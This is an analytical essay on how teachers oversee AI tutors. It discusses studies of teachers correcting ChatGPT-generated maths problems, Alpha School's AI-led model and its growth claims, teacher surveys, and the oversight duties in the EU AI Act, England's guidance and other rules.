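In *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?*, Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University and her colleagues recorded how seven middle school mathematics teachers corrected ChatGPT's output while using it to rewrite textbook problems around their students' interests. The teachers, who averaged nearly twelve years' experience, explained their thinking aloud while two researchers watched. They wrote 558 prompts to produce 143 problems, and 415 of those prompts were follow-ups to ChatGPT's first attempt at a problem.

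Many follow-ups simply asked for a better-known brand or celebrity. Others corrected a fault. The last column here is inferred from the teachers' requests:

| What the teacher corrected | Follow-up prompts | Example | Knowledge it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic numbers or quantities | 92 | Half a coin | Everyday sense |
| A situation unlike students' lives | 64 | Buying curtain rods, which became posters | The pupils |
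| Text that was hard to read | 27 | Too many words | The pupils and teaching |
| The mathematics | 16 | The decimals in the original had gone | The subject and the curriculum |
| Inappropriate or biased content | 9 | Tracking a person's weight | The pupils and teaching |

Corrections to the mathematics were fairly rare, probably because the teachers started from tested textbook problems. A tutor that invented its own problems might have needed many more. Most of the other corrections required no knowledge of mathematics, only a good idea of what twelve-year-olds buy, read and worry about.

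Spotting some faults requires two kinds of knowledge. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna reports that ChatGPT suggested the video game for such a lesson. Minecraft's world is made of blocks and has no true circles. Someone who understood circles but had never seen the game could easily have accepted the suggestion.

The teachers sometimes filled such gaps by asking ChatGPT, for instance, whether children still eat a snack called Takis or what a YouTube subscription costs. This is quick, but it isn't an independent check, because a model that is wrong about what teenagers like may well repeat the error when a teacher asks.

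Students noticed few of the faults that remained. When the researchers asked whether anything in a problem was inaccurate, only 18 of 446 responses named something specific. These students had less reason to look closely than the students who questioned their English grades, because an unrealistic price in a word problem does them no harm.

Checking each problem took about four minutes, so one new version of a ten-problem assignment would take 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions but soon found this unworkable. Students often wanted references to their own favourite game or singer, but a separate version for each of thirty pupils would take a teacher about 20 hours. Walkington said the effort hadn't shrunk over three years, even with training, as EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* reports.

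*Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) describes a newer system in which software evaluates the realism, readability and mathematical accuracy of such problems while keeping the teacher in the loop. This could save the teacher a good deal of work, but she might also stop looking for unrealistic quantities, such as half a coin, because she assumes the software has already checked for them.

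The seven teachers had two hours of training and were being watched, so they may have checked more carefully than they would have alone. The study also measured students' interest but not their learning. It is still good evidence of what experienced teachers look for when they do check.

### Guides instead of teachers

Alpha School, a network of private American schools, largely does without trained teachers. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work with adaptive software. According to CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students in 2 hours*, AI handles all the academic instruction, and the adults are called guides. In *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Randolph reports that these adults generally aren't trained educators.

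In its marketing, the company says a guide's job is to make pupils feel valued and motivated. Arshad (2026) reports in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* that guides don't plan lessons or grade homework. Their job is mainly to supervise behaviour, and a guide who does it well may help pupils a lot. The lab-in-charges in India helped their pupils in this way, but those pupils also had ordinary lessons with a mathematics teacher.

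Arshad reports that former employees told the news site 404 Media that Alpha's AI had produced faulty lesson plans and that, according to internal documents, these sometimes did more harm than good. If they are right, people at the company knew about faults that a guide who took no part in planning or grading would have had little chance of finding.

### What "twice as fast" means

Alpha says that its pupils learn twice as much as their peers. It bases this on MAP Growth, a standardised test that other schools also use. A third-grader with average reading scores might be expected to gain 7 points between autumn and winter, so if he gains 14, Alpha counts this as "2x growth" (Piper, 2026, *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*).

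Seven points is the median gain for similar pupils in other schools, so half of them gain more than that, and some gain 14 points, or "2x". The share who reach "2x" depends on how widely gains vary. If gains followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points, about 16% of these pupils would reach it at an ordinary school.

The measure is unreliable for older pupils who already read well. Piper gives the example of a ninth-grader at the 90th percentile, who is expected to gain only 0.23 points in a school year. A gain of 0.46 points would count as "2x" growth, and nearly half of similar pupils anywhere would achieve that. If he gained 2 points, which is within normal random variation, he would count as learning about nine times as fast as expected. If he were then averaged with a classmate who grew exactly as expected, the pair would show "5x growth".

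Alpha hasn't released the data behind its claims, but The New York Times obtained some of it. Arshad reports that 42% of pupils met the goal of doubling their growth in both mathematics and reading. About half of pupils in kindergarten to eighth grade missed the mathematics goal, and about one in five missed the reading goal. Among pupils who started the year at or below the national median in mathematics, only 37% met the goal by winter.

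These figures count more against the school's advertising than against the school itself. A pupil who grows 1.8 times as fast as expected misses the goal but is still doing very well. If only 16% of pupils elsewhere would double their expected growth in mathematics, Alpha's figure of about half would be impressive.

The comparison isn't fair, though. Alpha gives pupils large prizes for doing well on the tests, and its pupils have parents who can afford up to $75,000 a year and chose an unusual school. Pupils may also work longer than the advertised two hours. Guides and parents told Wired that some pupils worked late into the night to meet their goals.

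### Supporters, critics and public schools

Alpha's supporters include the US education secretary, Linda McMahon, who called it the most exciting thing she had seen in education in a long time. According to Piper, many parents know that the growth figures are exaggerated and like the school anyway. She tried the software and suspects that Alpha works for other reasons, perhaps partly because of the ambitious classmates. Her best guess is that children whom the school suits learn more there than they would in a conventional school, but not twice as much.

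Researchers are also divided, and some have mixed views themselves. Kelly Miller of Harvard told Randolph that Alpha's approach is better than what schools currently offer, but asked what the point was without a relationship between teacher and student. In a randomised experiment she co-wrote, physics students who used an AI tutor had median learning gains more than twice those of students in an active-learning class. That result is weak evidence about guides, because the students were at Harvard, their own professors had prepared the tutor, and Miller uses such tools to free class time for harder work with a teacher.

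Dan Goldhaber, an education researcher at the University of Washington, saw Alpha's mathematics software last year and thought it resembled established products such as IXL. If he is right, the unusual part of Alpha is how little the adults teach, and studies of IXL in classes with mathematics teachers can't show whether that approach works.

Public schools should provide a better test, since they can't choose their pupils or remove those who struggle. Unbound Academy, a free charter school in Arizona, uses Alpha's platform, and Piper considers its first-year results discouraging. But Unbound teaches online, so it is a poor test of what a guide in the room can do. Churchill (2026) reports in *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* that Texas turned down Alpha's application to open a charter school but later let it take part in the state's voucher programme.

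More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform, Arshad reports. Houston is trying it in two schools, where pupils have spent more time on the software than planned and had less time for other activities. The superintendent, Mike Miles, noticed this and still wants AI among the district's tools. He could see the problem from the timetable, but judging whether pupils spent the extra hours on the right work would take someone who knew the subject and looked at their answers.

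## What teachers say they know, and what rules require

Surveys reach far more teachers than field studies do, but in less depth. The largest is TALIS, the OECD's survey of teachers and principals, which 280,000 educators in 55 education systems answered in 2024, according to the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024*. It is good evidence of how many teachers have used AI or been trained in it, but very weak evidence of how many could catch an AI tutor's mistake.

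### Training and use

OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that, on average across the OECD, around one in three teachers had used AI in their work. The figure was about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under 20% in France and Japan. The most common uses were learning about or summarising a topic (68%) and planning lessons (64%), and the least common was reviewing data on pupils' participation or performance (25%).

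Those percentages appear to cover only the teachers who used AI, so about one teacher in twelve had used it to review pupils' data, the closest of these uses to overseeing an adaptive tutor. The survey may undercount this use, because a teacher who checks progress bars in a mathematics program every morning may not think of the program as AI.

Around 38% of teachers said that AI had been part of their professional learning in the past year, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. About two-thirds of teachers didn't use AI. Of these, 75% said they lacked the knowledge and skills, and only 12% said their school didn't allow it. So about half of all teachers say they don't know enough to use AI, let alone oversee it.

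Two researchers at European Schoolnet, a network of education ministries, told Euronews (2025) that teachers in countries with more AI use are also more likely to have had training in it. Training may well lead teachers to use AI, but a government keen on AI will probably promote both training and use. And a teacher who uses AI more doesn't necessarily check its output better.

American figures are similar. RAND found that the share of school districts that had trained teachers in AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later, though a district could count even if it had trained only some of its teachers. In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, half of teachers had had some training.

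Schools also lack teachers with subject knowledge. In a 2022 survey by England's National Foundation for Educational Research, 45% of secondary schools reported that non-specialists taught at least some of their mathematics lessons. The share of lessons taught by non-specialists must be much smaller, since a school with one such class counts the same as a school with ten. But a school that can't find a mathematics teacher has the most reason to buy an AI tutor, and nobody in the room will then be able to judge the tutor's explanations.

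### Why surveys can't show competence

The TALIS figures on AI are teachers' own reports, and teachers can give the same answer for very different reasons. Suppose two teachers both say they had AI training last year. One spent an afternoon learning to write prompts for worksheets, while the other learned that an AI tutor can mark a skill as mastered after a pupil makes three lucky guesses. The survey counts them equally, though only the second learned anything that would help her question what a tutor's dashboard shows.

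Asking teachers how confident they feel doesn't solve this. In the Greek grading experiment, teachers who said they were confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge an AI's harsh grade. Also, a teacher who has never heard of a guess rate can't know to rate herself lower for not understanding it.

A written test would be better than a self-rating. It could have teachers explain why a pupil who reached 0.98 in October might fail the same question in March. But a teacher could answer correctly and still not think of the explanation while teaching a class of thirty.

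How well a teacher can oversee an AI tutor also depends on the product and the school. The same teacher may oversee a tutor well if it shows her the pupils' answers, and badly if it shows her only coloured bars. So a test with planted faults could establish whether teachers can oversee a tutor, but a survey couldn't, even if they answered it honestly.

### What teachers in Punjab kept for themselves

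Interviews can show how teachers decide what to hand over to AI and what to check, though they can't measure competence either. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026 for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*. Many of the teachers used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the province had issued no guidance on how to use them.

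The researchers sorted each teacher's position on twelve tasks. These five show the pattern:

| Task | Teachers who accepted an AI draft or more | Teachers who used no AI | What teachers checked the result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning lessons | 9 | 0 | The syllabus |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 9 | 0 | The textbook |
| Marking quizzes | 6 | 3 | A marking scheme or answer key |
| Encouraging pupils | 2 | 11 | What they knew of the pupil |
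| Setting learning objectives | 0 | 1 | Their own goals for the class |

The remaining teachers accepted only ideas or checking from AI, or didn't make their position clear. Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers handed over part of a task when a standard outside the AI, such as a textbook, defined a correct result and they could apply that standard themselves. One computer science teacher had AI write a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests and kept checking them.

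Having the textbook wasn't enough if the teacher didn't understand the topic. One science teacher's first two lessons on differentiation, an unfamiliar topic, failed despite AI's help. The third worked, after the teacher had gone back to the textbook. Another teacher warned that AI could present wrong content in a polished structure, and that someone without a grounding in the subject would pass it on to the class.

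Other decisions depended on knowing the student. A biology teacher used AI to colour-code his students' marks question by question, but he said he wouldn't let a forecast based on those marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital. The two teachers who accepted AI drafts of encouraging messages either told the AI about the student's circumstances first or weighed its suggestions against them.

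Whether teachers could check AI's work didn't fully explain what they delegated to it. Three government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes even though the quizzes had answer keys. The reasons teachers in government schools gave were mostly about effort, since students expected to see that the teacher had done the marking. Four of the five private-school teachers accepted AI marking, compared with one of the six government-school teachers.

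Some teachers also had less time for checking than others. A mathematics teacher at a government school, with classes of 50 to 70, described being sent away to help with polio campaigns and elections, which could mean missing a month of lessons. This teacher expected that teachers who came back to such a backlog wouldn't even consider whether AI's effect was good or bad.

The evidence is 13 teachers' accounts of their own practice. Nobody watched them work, and one researcher did all the coding. Pakistani schools follow a prescribed textbook closely, and Farooq and colleagues expect a different pattern where teachers have more freedom over what to teach.

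The study is still useful for thinking about adaptive tutors, which make many decisions like those the Punjab teachers kept for themselves. A teacher can check a tutor's questions against the textbook, but the tutor also decides when a pupil has learned enough and what he needs next. A teacher who uses a chatbot chooses each time what to hand over, whereas a school that buys an adaptive tutor makes that choice for her when it buys the licence.

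### When the EU counts a tutor as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including outcomes "used to steer the learning process" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Taken literally, this covers nearly every adaptive tutor, because the software estimates what a pupil can do, such as add fractions, and uses the estimate to choose the next task.

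The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adopt a much narrower reading. They count only summative assessment, the kind that leads to a grade or qualification or closes a unit of study. Formative assessment, which helps a pupil improve along the way, doesn't make a system high-risk. The draft and the Commission's online list of examples, *Education and vocational training*, classify some typical products like this:

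- A program that adjusts the difficulty of tasks to a pupil's performance, or a tutor that gives him personalised feedback, is not high-risk.
- A learning assistant that reports grades, strengths and weaknesses after each unit is high-risk if the teacher uses its reports to help decide grades at the end of the term.
- A placement tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for a new student is high-risk.
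- A language app that students choose to use on their own is not high-risk, unless it leads to a recognised certificate.

The same kind of product can therefore be high-risk or not. A tutor is outside the high-risk class if a teacher looks at its mastery ticks to decide whom to sit with, but it is in that class if its maker sells it as a source of ticks that count for a fifth of the term's grade.

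This makes some sense because grades, unlike practice questions, can keep a pupil out of a course or a job. But a pathway can do similar damage without producing any grade. If software keeps a capable thirteen-year-old on easy arithmetic all year, he may not be ready for algebra the following autumn, even though no one formally decided to hold him back.

The narrow reading is also uncertain, because the draft lists automatically steering pupils' pathways as one use of an evaluation of learning outcomes, then excludes adaptive systems three paragraphs later. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) had already asked the Commission to clarify the education clause, partly because of undefined terms. The draft isn't binding, and the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026)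 in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

A school could also make a product high-risk itself. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's legal duties. A school might do this by grading pupils on the ticks from a practice program, and a head teacher could easily allow it without realising the legal effect. The original maker has no duty to help such a school if the maker clearly specified that the product was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

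None of the high-risk duties for education apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them. Those intended for public authorities, which probably include most state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

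### What the EU requires of makers and schools

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Articles 14 and 26 as they were in 2024. Article 14 is mainly a duty on makers. They have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong
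- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- step in or stop the system

This would rule out some bad designs, such as a high-risk tutor that lets a teacher move a pupil past a unit on Friday but assigns it again on Monday, which is hardly a real override. The requirement on automation bias is weaker, because people who know about the bias still show it. If a maker put a warning on the dashboard that the AI can make mistakes, teachers might stop noticing it within a week.

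Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Here the deployer is usually the school or the education authority. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The competence, authority and support that Article 26 requires correspond quite closely to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for oversight, except that the article leaves out the will to act. It also doesn't define competence or mention subject knowledge. Suppose a school asks its physical education teacher to check an AI's grades for algebra homework. He has had the maker's training and has permission to change any grade, but he can't tell whether a grade is right. He isn't competent in any useful sense, though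 a school short of staff might argue that he meets the rule.

Article 4, on AI literacy, also covers ordinary practice tutors. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Until July 2026, organisations had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level" for anyone.

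The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones in particular. A village school with six teachers, for example, could hardly examine its own staff in machine learning. But if the Commission keeps its narrow reading, Article 4 will be the only one of these three articles that covers an ordinary practice tutor. A school could comply by offering a decent online course, even if the teacher in charge of the tutor learned little from it.

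### England's standards for products

England has put most of the burden on suppliers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated in January, sets out what products should do before schools treat them as safe. It is guidance, not law, though parts of it refer to existing data protection and online safety laws.

Several of the standards deal with tutors that do pupils' thinking for them. By default, a product should start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step, and give the final answer or full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also record, and report to teachers, when pupils hand their thinking over to the software, for instance by pressing a button that reveals the answer or by pasting in text.

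This is a good measure for a non-specialist. If the report shows that a boy revealed the solution to 14 of his 20 questions, a supervisor who knows no mathematics can see that he has hardly practised. But a girl who confidently types 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4 and never asks for help would have a perfect record on this measure, so someone still has to look at her answers.

Because many supervisors aren't experts, the standards require that reports on attempts to reach prohibited content should be understandable to non-expert staff and shouldn't add too much to their work. Suppliers should also back their claims with robust and transparent evidence. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* says that AI should enhance high-quality teaching and not replace it, but doesn't specify what the teacher in the room must know.

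That gap matters more because the government intends its AI tutoring programme for disadvantaged pupils. Tes reported in December 2026 that researchers had warned that the evidence for AI tutors was "lacking". If these pupils' schools also struggle most to recruit mathematics teachers, the programme will depend heavily on how well the software works without such a teacher.

### UNESCO and American states

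UNESCO's *AI competency framework for teachers* (2024) sets out fifteen competencies in five areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, the foundations and applications of AI, teaching with AI, and using AI for professional development. Each area has three levels, from acquiring basic knowledge to creating something new with it. The framework is voluntary, and UNESCO wrote it mainly for governments that design teacher training.

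A teacher who reached the middle level would know much more about AI than most teachers do now. She would be more likely to suspect that a tick had expired or that a fluent explanation was wrong. But an AI competency framework doesn't cover the mathematics she would need to confirm her suspicion.

Some American states have instead made rules about who may be the teacher. A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2025. These laws cover colleges, not schools like Alpha. They put a qualified person formally in charge of the course but don't ensure that she reads what an AI tutor tells her students.

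The rules differ both in the knowledge they assume and in who has to supply it:

| Rule | Knowledge it assumes | Who must act | Do teachers probably have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits, automation bias, how to read its output | The maker, through design | Often not: 38% had any AI training in the past year |
| AI Act, Article 26 | "Competence", which it leaves undefined | The school or authority | Unclear, and it varies with the subject |
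| AI Act, Article 4 | General AI literacy, at no fixed level | Makers and schools, each for their own staff | Many have little, but the rule sets no minimum |
| England's standards | Enough to read a simple report | The supplier | Mostly yes |
| UNESCO's framework | AI, its ethics and how to teach with it | Governments and teachers | Often not: about half say they can't yet use AI |
| California and Illinois laws | The qualifications to teach the course | The college | Yes for the subject, unknown for AI |

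Only the state laws come close to requiring teachers to know the subject, even though subject knowledge does more than AI training to help a teacher catch an AI tutor's individual mistakes. A government that wanted better oversight of mathematics tutors might therefore gain more by training mathematics teachers than by giving everyone a course on AI, although the course would be much cheaper and quicker.

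### Who should carry the duty

People who want makers and school authorities to carry the duty can point out that only these organisations can fix many of the faults. A teacher can't change a guess rate, and she has too few pupils to discover that the software holds back children who are still learning English. Fixing a fault once also takes far less time than training everyone to work around it. i-Ready's maker says it reaches a million educators. Giving each of them a two-hour course would take two million hours, whereas an engineer might correct a bad setting in an afternoon.

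Fairness is another reason for this view. The Punjab teachers with the biggest classes and the most other duties mostly had to check AI's work alone, while several private-school teachers had planning tools and training. If the law made each teacher responsible for catching the software's mistakes, teachers in the poorest schools would have the least time to catch the most mistakes, and they would be blamed for faults they couldn't see.

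But makers have an interest in finding that their products work. They also don't know the pupils. No engineer could have known that the biology student's marks had dropped because he was in hospital, and a company that tried to collect such information about every child would create a serious privacy problem. A teacher can ask the student how he is feeling and see his expression when he answers.

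A teacher who isn't responsible for the tutor may also stop checking it, since she could reasonably assume that an officially approved product has no serious faults. Parents will still come to her when their child can't add fractions. It would be strange for her to tell them that his learning was the supplier's responsibility when she had watched him use the software all year.

This is a good argument for giving the teacher authority and time, but a weaker one for giving her full responsibility, which wouldn't by itself make her able to do the job. Ten minutes a day spent checking pathways adds up to 50 minutes a week, about one lesson. Farooq and colleagues argue that schools should count this checking as part of teachers' workload. A school that expects it without setting aside time will probably get very little of it.

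It would be better to make each fault the responsibility of whoever can find and correct it. Makers should be accountable for the answer keys, explanations and settings, and should show teachers the pupils' actual work. Education authorities should compare results across schools, pay for independent tests and make sure that someone who knows the subject regularly looks at each class's work. The teacher should decide what a particular pupil needs and be free to overrule the software.

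Divided duties can fail because each party assumes another is checking, so someone has to follow up on what teachers report. If Amina's teacher reports that dragging doesn't work on Amina's tablet, the authority can help other pupils who have the same kind of tablet only if the report reaches someone whose job is to look for those pupils.
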